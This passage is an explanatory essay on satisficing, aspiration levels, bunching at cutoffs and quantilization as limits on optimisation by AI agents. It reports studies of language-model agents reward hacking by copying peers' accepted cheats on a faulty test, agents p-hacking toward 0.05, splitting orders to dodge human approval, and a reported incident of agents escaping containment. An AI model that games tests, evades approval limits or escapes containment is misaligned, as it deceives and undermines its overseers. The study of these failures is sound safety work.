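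A threshold set at the group's average can stop limiting optimisation as that average rises, even where the agents don't affect one another's payoffs. Suppose half of all ordinary suppliers save the retailer 4 per cent, 40 per cent save it 6 per cent, and 10 per cent save it 20 per cent by skipping their safety tests. Each purchasing agent starts with a random supplier, keeps it if the saving meets the agent's threshold, and otherwise picks another at random the next month. With a fixed threshold of 5 per cent, about 80 of the hundred agents settle on careful suppliers that save 6 per cent, and about 20 on suppliers that skip the tests.

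Now suppose the threshold is the hundred agents' average saving. It starts at 6.4 per cent, so a saving of 6 per cent is too little. Only careless suppliers offer enough to meet it, and as more agents find them, the average rises. After twelve months, about 75 of the hundred agents buy from careless suppliers, and eventually all of them do. Maximising agents would also all choose careless suppliers, but sooner.

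### Content and discontent agents

Engineers have used this effect deliberately. In *Achieving Pareto Optimality Through Distributed Learning*, Marden, Young and Pao (2011) wanted to maximise a wind farm's total output. A turbine that takes more energy from the wind leaves less for the turbines behind it, and engineers understand these effects poorly. A turbine also can't observe what the others are doing. Marden and colleagues therefore designed a rule in which each agent uses only its own payoff, u, scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

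Each agent remembers a benchmark action and a benchmark payoff, and it is either content or discontent. A small number ε sets how often it experiments:

- A content agent repeats its benchmark action, except that with probability ε<sup>c</sup> it tries another one. It stays content as long as its action and payoff don't change. If either changes, it accepts the new action and payoff as its benchmark with probability ε<sup>1−u</sup> and otherwise becomes discontent.
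- A discontent agent picks any of its actions at random and becomes content with the result with probability ε<sup>1−u</sup>.

This is a satisficer in a loose sense, because it has no fixed cutoff. A higher payoff is more likely to satisfy it, as if it drew a new threshold each time.

The group maximises because these probabilities multiply. If all n agents are discontent and happen to try some combination of actions, the probability that they all accept it at once is

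ε<sup>1−u<sub>1</sub></sup> × ε<sup>1−u<sub>2</sub></sup> × … × ε<sup>1−u<sub>n</sub></sup> = ε<sup>n−W</sup>

where W is their total payoff. The higher the total, the more likely they are to settle, and this advantage grows as ε shrinks. Leaving takes a single experiment with probability ε<sup>c</sup>, whatever the combination. Marden and colleagues proved that, as ε approaches zero, the agents spend nearly all their time content with a combination that maximises W, even if it isn't a Nash equilibrium.

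In one worked example, a prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation pays each player ½, mutual defection pays each ⅓, and a lone defector gets ⅔ while the other player gets nothing. If two discontent players happen to cooperate, both accept the result with probability ε. For each of the other three combinations, that probability is ε<sup>4/3</sup>. If ε is 0.001, they are therefore ten times as likely to settle on cooperation when they try it as on any other combination, and if ε is one in a million, a hundred times as likely.

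Agents following satisficing rules can therefore jointly solve a maximisation problem that none of them represents. Whether that is good depends on whose payoffs W includes. For turbines, W is the power that the farm produces, but for two suppliers it is their joint profit, so the theorem describes a cartel and W leaves out the buyers' losses.

Giving the buyers agents of their own may not be enough for their losses to affect the outcome. The theorem assumes that every group of agents is affected by the rest, and Marden and colleagues give a counterexample showing that the result can fail without this assumption. The first agent gets ½ from action A and ¼ from action B, whatever the second agent does. The second agent can get at most ¼ if the first plays A, but ¾ if the first plays B. The highest total is 1, with the first agent playing B, yet the pair can remain in the long run at A with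 a total of only ¾. A discontent agent influences the outcome only by changing other agents' payoffs until they become discontent too, and here the second agent cannot change the first agent's payoff. A buyer is in the same position if its complaints and cancellations never affect a supplier's profits.

The theorem also describes what happens in the very long run. The proof requires c to be larger than the number of agents. With a hundred agents and ε = 0.1, a content agent would experiment less than once in 10<sup>100</sup> rounds. So although Marden and colleagues proved that such a rule can find the best total, a large group that followed it as written would never get there in practice. Later work addresses some of the practical obstacles. *Distributed Learning in the Presence of Disturbances* (2016) extends the theorem to payoffs with random disturbances. *Decentralized Optimal Equilibrium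 Learning Over Dynamic Networks* (2026) lets agents signal to one another whether they are content, over connections that sometimes fail, and bounds how much payoff they can expect to lose within a finite time.

### Thresholds that stay put

Fixed thresholds don't rise in this way, but they can produce the same outcome if someone happens to set them at the right level. Suppose each of the two suppliers has a fixed profit threshold and switches with some probability whenever it misses that threshold.

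| Profit threshold | Where the suppliers end up |
|---|---|
| 0 or less | wherever they started |
| above 0, up to 1 | low prices, unless both started high |
| above 1, up to 2 | high prices |
| above 2 | nowhere, since one of them is always dissatisfied |

A fixed threshold between 1 and 2 leads to collusion as surely as a moving aspiration level does. But someone must know the payoffs to choose it, whereas a moving level can reach that range by itself. Adjustment also helps when a target is unattainable. In simulations by Shinriki and colleagues, an agent with such a target lost less payoff if it adjusted the target in response to evidence.

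Pradelski and Tarbush (2024), in *Satisficing Equilibrium*, study fixed thresholds in all kinds of games. Their thresholds apply to an action's rank instead of its payoff. Agent i is satisfied if its action is among its k<sub>i</sub> best replies to the others' actions, and in a satisficing equilibrium every agent is satisfied. If every k<sub>i</sub> is 1, all agents play their best reply, and the result is a Nash equilibrium without randomised actions.

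One example is a game in which two players each ask for between 11 and 20 shekels. Each gets the amount they ask for, and a player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets 20 extra. Maximisers never settle on fixed requests, because the best reply to 20 is 19, the best reply to 19 is 18, and so on down to 11, where the best reply is 20 again. If each player also accepts a second-best reply, both can keep asking for 20. In experiments, people tended to ask for high amounts.

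This kind of stability is common. Only about 63 per cent of games have a Nash equilibrium without randomised actions. Pradelski and Tarbush proved that if one agent accepts its second-best reply and the others play their best, the share of games without an equilibrium shrinks exponentially as the number of agents grows. They also proved that if every agent keeps switching to one of its k best replies, where k is at least two, the group settles in nearly all games with many agents. These shares count every possible set of preferences equally, but in real markets some preferences are more common than others. Some games also have no such equilibrium even when k is large.

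For a group of AI agents, this suggests that a little fixed slack can end a round of undercutting that maximisers would continue forever. The outcome they settle on may still be bad. In a prisoner's dilemma each player has only two actions, so if both accept their second-best reply, every outcome is an equilibrium, including the worst. The rank of a reply also doesn't show how much an agent gives up by accepting it. A player who stays at 20 shekels, for example, forgoes a payoff of 39. The outcome is stable only as long as the slack remains. A player whose aspiration level rose after seeing someone else collect 39 would no longer be satisfied with 20.

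### What AI agents accept after seeing their peers' work

The agents discussed so far follow rules that can be written in a few lines. AI agents built on language models have no explicit aspiration level, but what they treat as acceptable can still shift when they see what other agents have done. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. Reward hacking means cheating on a task to pass an automated check. The experiments measure whether agents break a rule more often when their peers have broken it. They do not test aspiration learning, because no agent had a numerical level that rose or fell with its payoffs.

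Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code could not pass. The instructions forbade code written just to pass that test. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the fault. Agents in teams could open a shared record of their teammates' earlier code, with each piece marked as accepted or rejected.

When agents based on gpt-5.6-luna worked alone, 7 per cent of them cheated. In teams, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced this difference to the team instructions, which told agents that the system would accept code if it passed the tests they could see. Among agents who saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work. A later experiment varied the number of accepted cheats in the record.

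| Accepted cheats in the record | gpt-5.6-luna | gpt-4.1 | gpt-5.6-terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44% | 9% | 17% |
| 1 | 96% | 86% | 58% |
| 3 | 100% | 94% | 68% |

The first accepted cheat made most of the difference. Claude Opus 5.5, however, never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, so training can apparently protect a model against this kind of influence.

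Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat may act as permission, or may simply show the agent a method that works. To separate these explanations, Vaid showed agents identical cheats with different labels. When the record included a line saying that an audit had later overturned the approval, copying fell from 96 to 68 per cent, which supports the permission explanation. But 68 per cent is still a large majority, which supports the other explanation. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of 172 agents who saw a cheat in the record went on to cheat. If the retailer's purchasing agents shared a log of their deals, approving one deal with a careless supplier could change what the other agents consider permissible. Even if the deal were rejected, they would still learn where to find a 20 per cent saving.

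Vaid tested how far a cheat could spread by building twelve networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, without labels, and one planted agent cheated in every round. The share of cheating agents rose from 11 per cent in the first round after the cheat to 30 per cent three rounds later. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. When planted honest agents posted warnings that the test was faulty, the share after three rounds was 12 per cent. Warnings were much less effective once the system had accepted a cheat. In smaller teams, 82 per cent of agents cheated after a warning if the record marked the cheat as accepted, and 20 per cent if it had no label.

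The change in behaviour only partly carried over to new tasks. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 per cent cheated on a second problem with an empty record, compared with 32 per cent of agents whose first record had been empty. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39 per cent. In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem. A lasting rise in an aspiration level would probably have carried over more consistently, so these agents seem to have responded mostly to their immediate situation.

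Another experiment from the same month found a much weaker influence. Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026), in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, gave 1,260 agents from seven models coding tasks that they could not solve honestly. The agents shared a team chat with a scripted teammate. They cheated in 66.2 per cent of cases when the teammate wrote that it had cheated and that everyone did so, 55.7 per cent when it wrote that it had reported the problem honestly, and 62.9 per cent when it wrote nothing.

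Several differences between the experiments could explain the gap. In Ozer and colleagues' experiment, three supposed earlier failures put the agents under pressure, so most cheated without any encouragement. Each agent had a different task and could not copy a teammate's code, and the cheating teammate's message didn't mention that anyone had accepted its work. Some models also cheat nearly always or never, and Ozer and colleagues found that peers affected only models without such a fixed tendency. An honest example lowered cheating by more than a dishonest one raised it, so peers can also raise an agent's standards.

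Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, so the percentages don't apply directly to deployed agents. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a real case in which unwanted behaviour seems to have spread through a message board used by a swarm of agents. The strength of the board's influence is still unclear, because the agents probably found it only when they were already looking for ways to cheat.

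## Bunching at fixed cutoffs

The programming agents in Vaid's experiments cheated to pass a test that somebody else had set. Such a test is a fixed cutoff, like a pass mark or a legal limit. Unlike an aspiration level, it doesn't move, so agents can find out what they need and arrange to have just enough. This causes bunching, an excess of cases just on the favourable side of the cutoff.

Suppose many of the retailer's purchasing agents report savings of almost exactly 5 per cent. They may have stopped working on each deal once it saved 5 per cent, although they could have saved 8, in which case their own threshold limits optimisation pressure. Or the retailer may refuse any deal that saves less than 5 per cent, and agents stuck at 4 per cent may have exaggerated the old price to make the saving look larger. The retailer's cutoff would then be creating pressure that would not otherwise exist.

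Deals can peak at 5 per cent because agents stop early or because they push to reach the cutoff, and the gap beside the peak, not its size, shows which. Deals are missing above 5 per cent if the agents stopped early, since some would otherwise have ended up there, and just below it if they pushed to reach the cutoff. A sequential satisficer that draws whole deals at random doesn't bunch, because it accepts the first deal it draws at or above 5 per cent, whether that is 5, 7 or 12.

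### Measuring the excess

*Bunching* (Kleven, 2016) reviews the methods economists use to measure bunching. They developed these methods to study taxes and have since applied them to education, regulation and private-sector prices, among other things. The paper distinguishes kinks, where the slope of an agent's reward changes, from notches, where the reward itself jumps. A higher tax rate that applies only to income above $50,000 creates a kink, and a pass mark creates a notch.

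The researcher plots how many cases fall at each value, sets aside the region around the cutoff, and fits a smooth curve to the rest. Extending the curve across the gap gives an estimate of what the distribution would have been without the cutoff. The excess B is the share of cases above this curve at the peak. Dividing it by h<sub>0</sub>, the height of the curve at the cutoff, gives a normalised measure:

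b = B / h<sub>0</sub>

At a notch, the researcher also counts the cases missing on the unfavourable side. The online guide Method Atlas explains that a kink produces a spike without this gap.

The method assumes that agents move only a short distance and that the distribution would have been smooth without the cutoff. The second assumption fails if people like round numbers, since prices then cluster at $100 whether or not a rule applies there. It helps to have data from before the cutoff existed or after the opportunity to manipulate disappeared.

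A simpler method compares cases just above a cutoff with cases just below it, on the assumption that they differ only by luck. *Identifying Causal Effects under Kink Setting* (2024) explains that this assumption fails when agents can choose their side of the cutoff, and that researchers then use bunching methods instead.

### A pass mark of 60

Suppose the pass mark is 60 and 2 per cent of agents would get each score around it. Each agent can add up to 5 points to its score, but does so only if that lets it pass.

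| Score | Share without a pass mark | Share with a pass mark of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 54 | 2% | 2% |
| each score from 55 to 59 | 2% | 0% |
| 60 | 2% | 12% |
| 61 | 2% | 2% |

The excess at 60 is 10 percentage points, so b = 10/2 = 5, which matches how far the agents could move. Only one in six of the agents that score 60 would have done so anyway, and the group's average underlying score is 57.5. An evaluator who sees a 60 learns little more than that the agent's underlying score is between 55 and 60, though a score of 75 still means what it did before.

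We can't infer how the agents moved from the excess alone. If b were 2, every agent could have been able to add 2 points, or 40 per cent of agents could have been able to add 5. We can distinguish these cases by the gap, since scores of 58 and 59 disappear in the first, while scores from 55 to 59 each become 40 per cent rarer in the second.

A contest would put more total pressure on the score than this cutoff does. If the evaluator gave a prize to the highest scorer, any agent with a chance of winning would have a reason to add all 5 points. With a pass mark, agents at 54 and 61 do nothing, and an agent at 59 adds only one point. This limits the total pressure, but all of it falls near the pass mark, where the evaluator most needs the score to be accurate.

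How much this matters depends on how the agents get the extra points. A score of 60 still reflects the ability the exam is meant to measure if the agents studied to reach it, but not if they altered their answers after the exam.

### Raising the pass mark in response

Computer scientists study this problem under the name strategic classification. In *Strategic Classification* (2016), Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues model it as a game with two moves. An evaluator first publishes a rule f for accepting or rejecting agents. Each agent has true features x and chooses what features y to show, at a cost c(x, y). In simplified form, the agent maximises

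f(y) − c(x, y)

where f(y) is 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection. The evaluator wants to accept the agents that deserve it on their true features, and chooses f knowing how they will respond. For one broad class of costs, Hardt and colleagues give an efficient way to find a nearly optimal rule. For arbitrary costs, they show that even coming close to the best rule is computationally hard.

In the exam, the evaluator's best response is to raise the pass mark to 65. Agents from 60 to 64 then add enough points to reach it and agents from 55 to 59 can't, so the right agents pass. But the agents from 60 to 64, who all deserve to pass, now have to manipulate their scores to do so.

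Raising the pass mark no longer corrects for manipulation if agents differ in how many points they can add to their scores. Suppose half can add 5 points and half can't add any. With a pass mark of 60, 5 per cent of agents pass when they should fail. With a pass mark of 65, 5 per cent fail when they should pass, all of them agents that couldn't manipulate. At marks in between, some agents pass wrongly and others fail wrongly, but the total is still 5 per cent.

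Each agent in this model responds to the rule on its own. In *Strategic Classification With Externalities*, Chen, Hossain and colleagues (2024) let one agent's manipulation affect others, and proved that under certain assumptions the agents have a single equilibrium that can be computed efficiently. Such effects are strong when places are limited. If the evaluator passes the top fifth instead of everyone above 60, and all agents near the cutoff add 5 points, the cutoff also rises by 5 points. The same agents pass, though all of them have spent resources on the extra points. A fixed cutoff at least avoids this escalation, because it does not move when scores rise.

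### New York exam scores

Until the state reformed the system, New York schools graded their own students' Regents Examinations, which students must pass to graduate from high school. In *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, Dee, Dobbie and colleagues (2019) found too few scores just below the important cutoffs and too many at or just above them. In the 2016 version of the study, they estimated that teachers had inflated about 40 per cent of the scores near the cutoffs.

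The researchers used a series of reforms to check that manipulation had caused the pattern. The tampering appeared to end after New York centralised grading, according to a summary from the Fordham Institute. A pattern caused by a quirk in the exam would probably have persisted after the graders changed.

The reforms also let researchers estimate how score inflation affected students. An inflated score raised a student's chance of graduating by about 17 percentage points and lowered their chance of taking advanced coursework by about 10. Students on the edge of graduation benefited, while some stronger students apparently moved on without a solid grasp of the introductory material. A false pass can therefore harm the student as well as mislead colleges and employers.

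Teachers pushed their students' scores over the cutoff. The Fordham Institute's summary quotes the suggestion that manipulation was a "cultural norm" in the schools, meant to spare students the consequences of failing. The same could happen with the purchasing agents. If one agent's saving comes out at 4.8 per cent, a second agent that checks the figures may round it up to be helpful, and neither would look like a maximiser.

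### The four-hour target in English hospitals

In 2004, England required hospitals to discharge, admit or transfer 98 per cent of emergency patients within four hours of arrival. The government later lowered the figure to 95 per cent. Managers could lose their jobs for missing the target, according to NBER's *The Effect of Wait Time Targets in Emergency Departments*, a summary of research by Gruber, Hoe and Stoye.

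The four-hour target gave hospitals a strong reason to finish with a patient at three hours and fifty minutes, but little reason to hurry once four hours had passed. Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2023), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, used bunching methods to estimate what would have happened without the target. It cut the time that affected patients spent in the emergency department by 21 minutes. Doctors also treated patients more intensively and admitted more of them. Some of those admissions may have been a way to meet the target, since admitting a patient ends their time in the emergency department, as sending them home does.

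Mortality nevertheless fell by 14 per cent. In a 2019 draft, Gruber and colleagues compared patients of different severity and departments with different levels of crowding, and concluded that the shorter waits, rather than the extra treatment, probably saved the lives. In an article for VoxEU, they cautioned that this part of the evidence isn't causal, so the reason for the fall in mortality is less well established than the fall itself.

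Bunching by itself doesn't show that a cutoff has failed. Teachers could change a score without changing what a student knew, but hospitals mostly met the target by getting patients through sooner, which was what the government wanted. The result might have been worse if staff could have altered the recorded arrival times. With an AI agent, the result likewise depends on whether it can reach the cutoff more easily by dishonest means than by honest ones, and an agent with access to the records often can.

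### AI agents and the 0.05 cutoff

Many research fields call a result "statistically significant" when its p-value is below a fixed cutoff of 0.05. The p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there is no real effect. A researcher can p-hack by trying one analysis after another until p falls below 0.05, then reporting only that analysis. An AI agent can do this much faster than a person.

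An agent that keeps making new attempts until one gives a p-value below 0.05 is a sequential satisficer. If there is no real effect and each attempt is independent, it needs 20 attempts on average, and the p-values it reports are spread evenly between 0 and 0.05. They bunch just under the cutoff if the agent instead starts from a p-value of 0.06 and makes small changes, such as dropping a few participants, until it gets just below 0.05. A search for bunching would therefore detect an agent that adjusts its analysis slightly but could miss one that keeps starting afresh.

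Kucharski's *The era of the statisticAIn?* describes a case with no intent to deceive. He gave Claude Code data on the behaviour of 100 people and asked whether there were any interesting patterns. The agent compared every pair of variables and reported the strongest result, a link between more education and fewer leisure activities (p = 0.019). A dataset with ten unrelated variables would have 45 pairs, and if the tests were independent, the chance of at least one reaching 0.019 by luck would be about 58 per cent. Claude Code disclosed that it had tried all the pairs, so a careful reader could discount the finding.

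McShane, Gal and Duhachek found that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude treat results on either side of the 0.05 cutoff as different in kind, as people often do. An agent with that habit doesn't need an instruction to get below 0.05, because it already treats that value as the point where a finding becomes good enough.

A task in *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026), a set of tests for AI research agents, adds pressure from a supervisor. The agent plays the first author of a paper, and the supervisor has ordered it to report the one significant result, with p = 0.031, and suppress eleven other experiments. Even if none of the twelve effects were real, there would be a 46 per cent chance of at least one p-value below 0.05. The usual correction divides 0.05 by 12, and the reported p-value is above the new cutoff of 0.0042. The agent has to rate the instruction and reply to the supervisor. But the task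 description mentions the correction and calls the omission selective reporting, so an agent could do well here and still p-hack in a project where nobody points out the problem.

An agent may also fail such a test because it doesn't know the correction, or because it knows it but gives in. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) makes this distinction for analysts in general, and leaves open whether language models make analysis more or less reliable. Better models should fail less often from ignorance, but they may also get better at finding an analysis that passes.

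The evidence from programming is more direct, since many of Vaid's agents did cheat to pass. But they had no honest way to pass, so this doesn't show how often they would cheat if they were just short of a mark they could reach with more work. An experiment could give agents a task with continuous scores, vary the pass mark at random, and look for a peak in the scores that moves with the mark.

### Splitting activity to stay under a limit

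Some cutoffs give agents a reason to stay below them. Suppose the retailer requires human approval for any order above $10,000. An agent that needs $30,000 worth of goods can avoid approval by placing four orders of $7,500. None of these orders is close to the limit, so a check for bunching just below $10,000 finds nothing. As with the fishing boats, limiting each one also does little to limit the total. A hundred agents could each place one $9,900 order and spend $990,000 without approval, even if none of them intended to evade the rule.

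The retailer can respond by adding up related orders, such as all orders to the same supplier in a month. Somebody then has to decide what counts as related. If the definition is narrow, agents can split orders across suppliers, and if it is broad, ordinary purchases will need approval too.

California's SB 53, a law on the most powerful AI models, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It imposes its heaviest duties on frontier developers with annual revenues above $500 million, including the revenues of affiliates, according to the National Law Review. A company therefore can't stay below either cutoff by training a model in stages or dividing itself into subsidiaries.

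### Training-compute cutoffs

The EU's AI Act, which has a lower cutoff than SB 53, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Training compute is a proxy for what a model can do. Developers would be gaming it if they kept a model just under the limit to avoid the rules, or moved work into a form that the rules don't count.

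The best recent evidence comes from *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer. It reports that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 used fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, including some that advanced the frontier. The details point to better efficiency rather than bunching below the California cutoff.

Bunching would put models just below 10<sup>26</sup>, but many of these models used "considerably less", according to a post by Kaplan quoted in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). The total includes reinforcement learning, so Anthropic did not get under the figure by leaving out the later stages of training. The company was also below it before SB 53 became law. In March 2025, Anthropic told the software developer Willison (2025) that Claude Sonnet 3.7 would not count as a 10<sup>26</sup> model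 and that future models would be much bigger. This date isn't decisive, because the number was already familiar from a 2023 US executive order.

Since June 2026, Anthropic has also recommended a stricter cutoff of 10<sup>25</sup> operations, according to remarks by its co-founder Sam McCandlish in IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. McCandlish expected the change to affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently. A company that had designed its models to avoid the rules would have little reason to propose this change.

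We can't infer from this what other developers do. To test for bunching, an outsider would need the training compute of many recent models, and companies usually keep those figures secret for competitive reasons. There may also be too few frontier models for the method, which economists typically apply to large administrative datasets, and one or two models just under a limit wouldn't establish bunching.

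Efficiency gains can undermine a fixed cutoff even if nobody games it. Suppose a model needs 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations this year, and better methods cut that to a third. Next year's equally capable model needs only 10<sup>26</sup> and no longer exceeds California's limit. A commenter on backslashN's post guessed that new methods had brought a gain of about this size in 2026. The commenter also thought Anthropic's largest models might still be above 10<sup>26</sup>, which is consistent with a statement about "most" models. BackslashN worried that international agreements based on monitoring large computing clusters would miss dangerous projects.

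*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that OpenAI agents broke out of containment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and that California said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. McCandlish blamed reliance on the compute cutoff for this gap. But a law can also set a threshold for how much harm an incident must cause before anyone has to report it, so the episode is weak evidence about compute cutoffs in particular.

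Legislators can update a cutoff or base it on a different measure. SB 53 requires the California Department of Technology to review the definition of a frontier model every year, starting by January 1, 2027. A Michigan bill uses spending instead of compute, with cutoffs of $100 million for a developer's total over the past year and $5 million for a single model, according to the Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*. Spending cutoffs have much the same weakness, because more efficient training also costs less.

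### A limit on pretraining loss

Another proposed cutoff would be easier to game. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested shared limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Developers would commit not to cross each limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training, so lower is better.

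In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) support such limits as part of a wider scheme but think developers could game them. They point out that a model could be extremely capable without using the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text slightly worse, so its loss would rise although its abilities hardly changed. Kaplan raised the same objection and thought evasion would cost almost nothing, according to another Chinese report, 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026).

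Developers could also obey the limit honestly and put more work into reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining and doesn't affect the loss. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but they score 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of capability that Kaplan used. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but also a lower capability score (137 against 149), so a limit on loss would have stopped the less capable model first.

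Kaplan worries that the limit could push developers towards reinforcement learning, which may carry greater alignment risks. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that developers could also use the waiting time to find better ways to train models. Alongside loss, Kaplan would track a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. Several measures are harder to game together than one, but developers and regulators would have to agree on several limits, and some of these abilities are much harder to measure than loss.

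### Hidden, random and graduated cutoffs

New York's remedy was to keep the cutoffs but take grading away from the schools. For AI agents, this means the agent doing the work should not produce or edit the record used to decide whether it passes. Independent checking takes time and money, and the checker may know less about the case than the agent does. Checking also doesn't stop an agent from searching until it finds an honest-looking result that passes.

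*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) addresses that kind of search. Scientists often preregister a study by committing to an analysis before seeing the results. This doesn't work well when a language model produces the data, because a researcher can try many prompts in private and then register the one that gave p < 0.05. The proposed solution is to register the analysis for the next language model, which the researcher can't have tried. The researcher then has to wait for that model, and the result may change simply because the new model is different, even if the original finding was right.

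An evaluator can also hide the cutoff so that agents can't aim just above it, but they can learn it from their results. If the cutoff is a whole number from 1 to 100, an agent that can submit any score and is told only whether it passed can find it in at most seven attempts by halving the range each time. A hundred agents that each try a different score and share their results can find it in one round. Hiding the cutoff also leaves honest agents unsure how much work is enough. And a government can't reasonably punish companies for crossing a legal limit that it refuses to disclose.

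A graduated cutoff removes the jump in reward. Suppose the reward rises evenly from nothing at a score of 50 to the full amount at 70, and each added point takes effort worth 10 per cent of the full reward. With a single pass mark of 60, an agent at 55 would put in effort worth 50 per cent of the reward to gain all of it. On the graduated scale, each point brings only 5 per cent, so no agent adds any.

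If a point costs only 4 per cent, every agent from 50 to 69 adds points. That is 40 per cent of all agents, compared with the 10 per cent that manipulated their scores under the pass mark. Agents from 65 to 69 stop at 70, so the share at 70 rises from 2 to 12 per cent. Bunching therefore reappears at the top of the scale, this time at a kink. Graduated rewards help when manipulation costs a lot, but AI agents may make it cost very little.

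Some decisions are also all or nothing, such as whether to award a diploma. A law can phase in its duties, with lighter ones at 10<sup>25</sup> operations and heavier ones at 10<sup>26</sup>, but each step is still a notch, though a smaller one, and the lowest step covers more developers. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that a 10<sup>25</sup> cutoff could burden smaller developers and give richer laboratories an advantage. Sacks put leading models at about 10<sup>27</sup> operations. Kaplan's figures, published four days after those remarks, suggest that this is too high for most Claude models, which weakens the claim that 10<sup>25</sup> lies far below the frontier.

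The evaluator could instead draw the pass mark at random after the agents have submitted their work. If the mark is equally likely to be any whole number from 51 to 70, an agent with a score of 55 has a 25 per cent chance of passing and one with 65 has a 75 per cent chance. An agent that cares only about its average reward has the same incentives as on the graduated scale, and the evaluator can still give a plain pass or fail. But two agents with equal scores may get different results by luck.

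Braverman and Garg (2020), in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*, show that random acceptance can be worth this unfairness. In their model, the most efficient rule, counting both accuracy and the effort qualified agents spend to look better, has to be random. In many cases it leaves no agent with a reason to change its features. But the evaluator then has a reason to abandon the rule. If no agent has manipulated its features, a score of 65 is accurate, and rejecting it by lottery seems pointless. Once agents expect the evaluator to abandon the rule, they start manipulating again.

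Random cutoffs are also weaker against many agents than against one. A purchasing agent with a score of 52 passes only one time in ten. If its owner can submit the same work through twenty copies, each with its own random cutoff, the chance that at least one passes is 88 per cent. The evaluator can prevent this by using the same random cutoff for all twenty, provided it can tell they belong to the same owner.

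## Quantilization with many agents

A random pass mark is hard for agents to target. A quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2015, randomises the agent's own choice instead. It ranks the actions in a base distribution by the proxy and draws at random from the top fraction q. No action can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution, a limit that the threshold rule lacks. But this limit applies to one agent making one choice, and it can weaken quickly when several quantilizers act together.

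### One agent and one draw

The base distribution D is again the deals that human buyers ordinarily make. The agent ranks these deals by saving and keeps the best ones until they make up a share q of the deals humans make. It then draws one of them in proportion to how often humans choose it. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) states the rule exactly. An action above the cutoff gets probability D(a)/q, the action at the cutoff gets the remaining probability, and all other actions get none.

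| Deal | Human buyers | Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | Maximiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saves 2% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Saves 4% | 35% | 0% | 0% |
| Saves 6% | 12% | 70% | 0% |
| Saves 12% | 2.9% | 29% | 0% |
| Saves 20%, no safety tests | 0.1% | 1% | 100% |

In this invented example, the quantilizer raises the average saving from about 3.5 to 7.9 per cent. It also makes an untested shipment ten times as likely, but the chance is still only 1 in 100.

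The cost guarantee follows in one line. Let C(a) be the hidden cost of action a, which is never negative and which the agent doesn't know, and let c be its average over the base distribution. Since the quantilizer's probability Q(a) is at most D(a)/q,

expected cost = Σ Q(a)C(a) ≤ Σ D(a)C(a)/q = c/q

If an untested shipment costs the retailer $1 million and no other deal has a hidden cost, then c is $1,000 for human buyers and the guarantee is $10,000. The quantilizer in the table costs the retailer exactly $10,000 on average, because all the untested shipments are in its top tenth. The maximiser costs the retailer $1 million.

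According to a summary of Taylor's paper by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), quantilization is optimal among strategies that keep costs low in this sense. In the worst case, the costly action is the one whose probability the agent has raised by the largest factor, so raising any action's probability by a factor of more than 1/q weakens the guarantee. Within that limit, the agent gets the highest expected proxy score by raising the probabilities of the highest-scoring actions by the full factor of 1/q.

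Demski and Garrabrant have the designer choose an acceptable expected cost r and set q to c/r. With c at $1,000 and r at $5,000, q would be 0.2. They also warn that the designer may be tempted to keep lowering q, because performance seems to improve. The risk grows at the same time, until the agent fails, possibly without warning. If the retailer in the example kept lowering q because the savings kept rising, it would reach q = 0.001, where every deal is untested.

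An agent can quantilize without a full list of actions by drawing 1,000 actions from the base distribution and picking one at random from the best 100. The factor of 1/q still holds exactly, because an action that appears 1,000 × D(a) times on average can't fill more than that many of the 100 places on average. Best-of-n sampling is the same procedure, but keeps only the best action.

### When the guarantee holds

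Taylor's result covers hidden costs but not hidden benefits. Carey extended the analysis by splitting an agent's true performance into the proxy reward the designer wrote down and an implicit reward the designer left out. The human demonstrations must be adequate, meaning that their average implicit reward is at least −k. If the designer leaves something out of the instructions, the demonstrators must still get it roughly right in practice.

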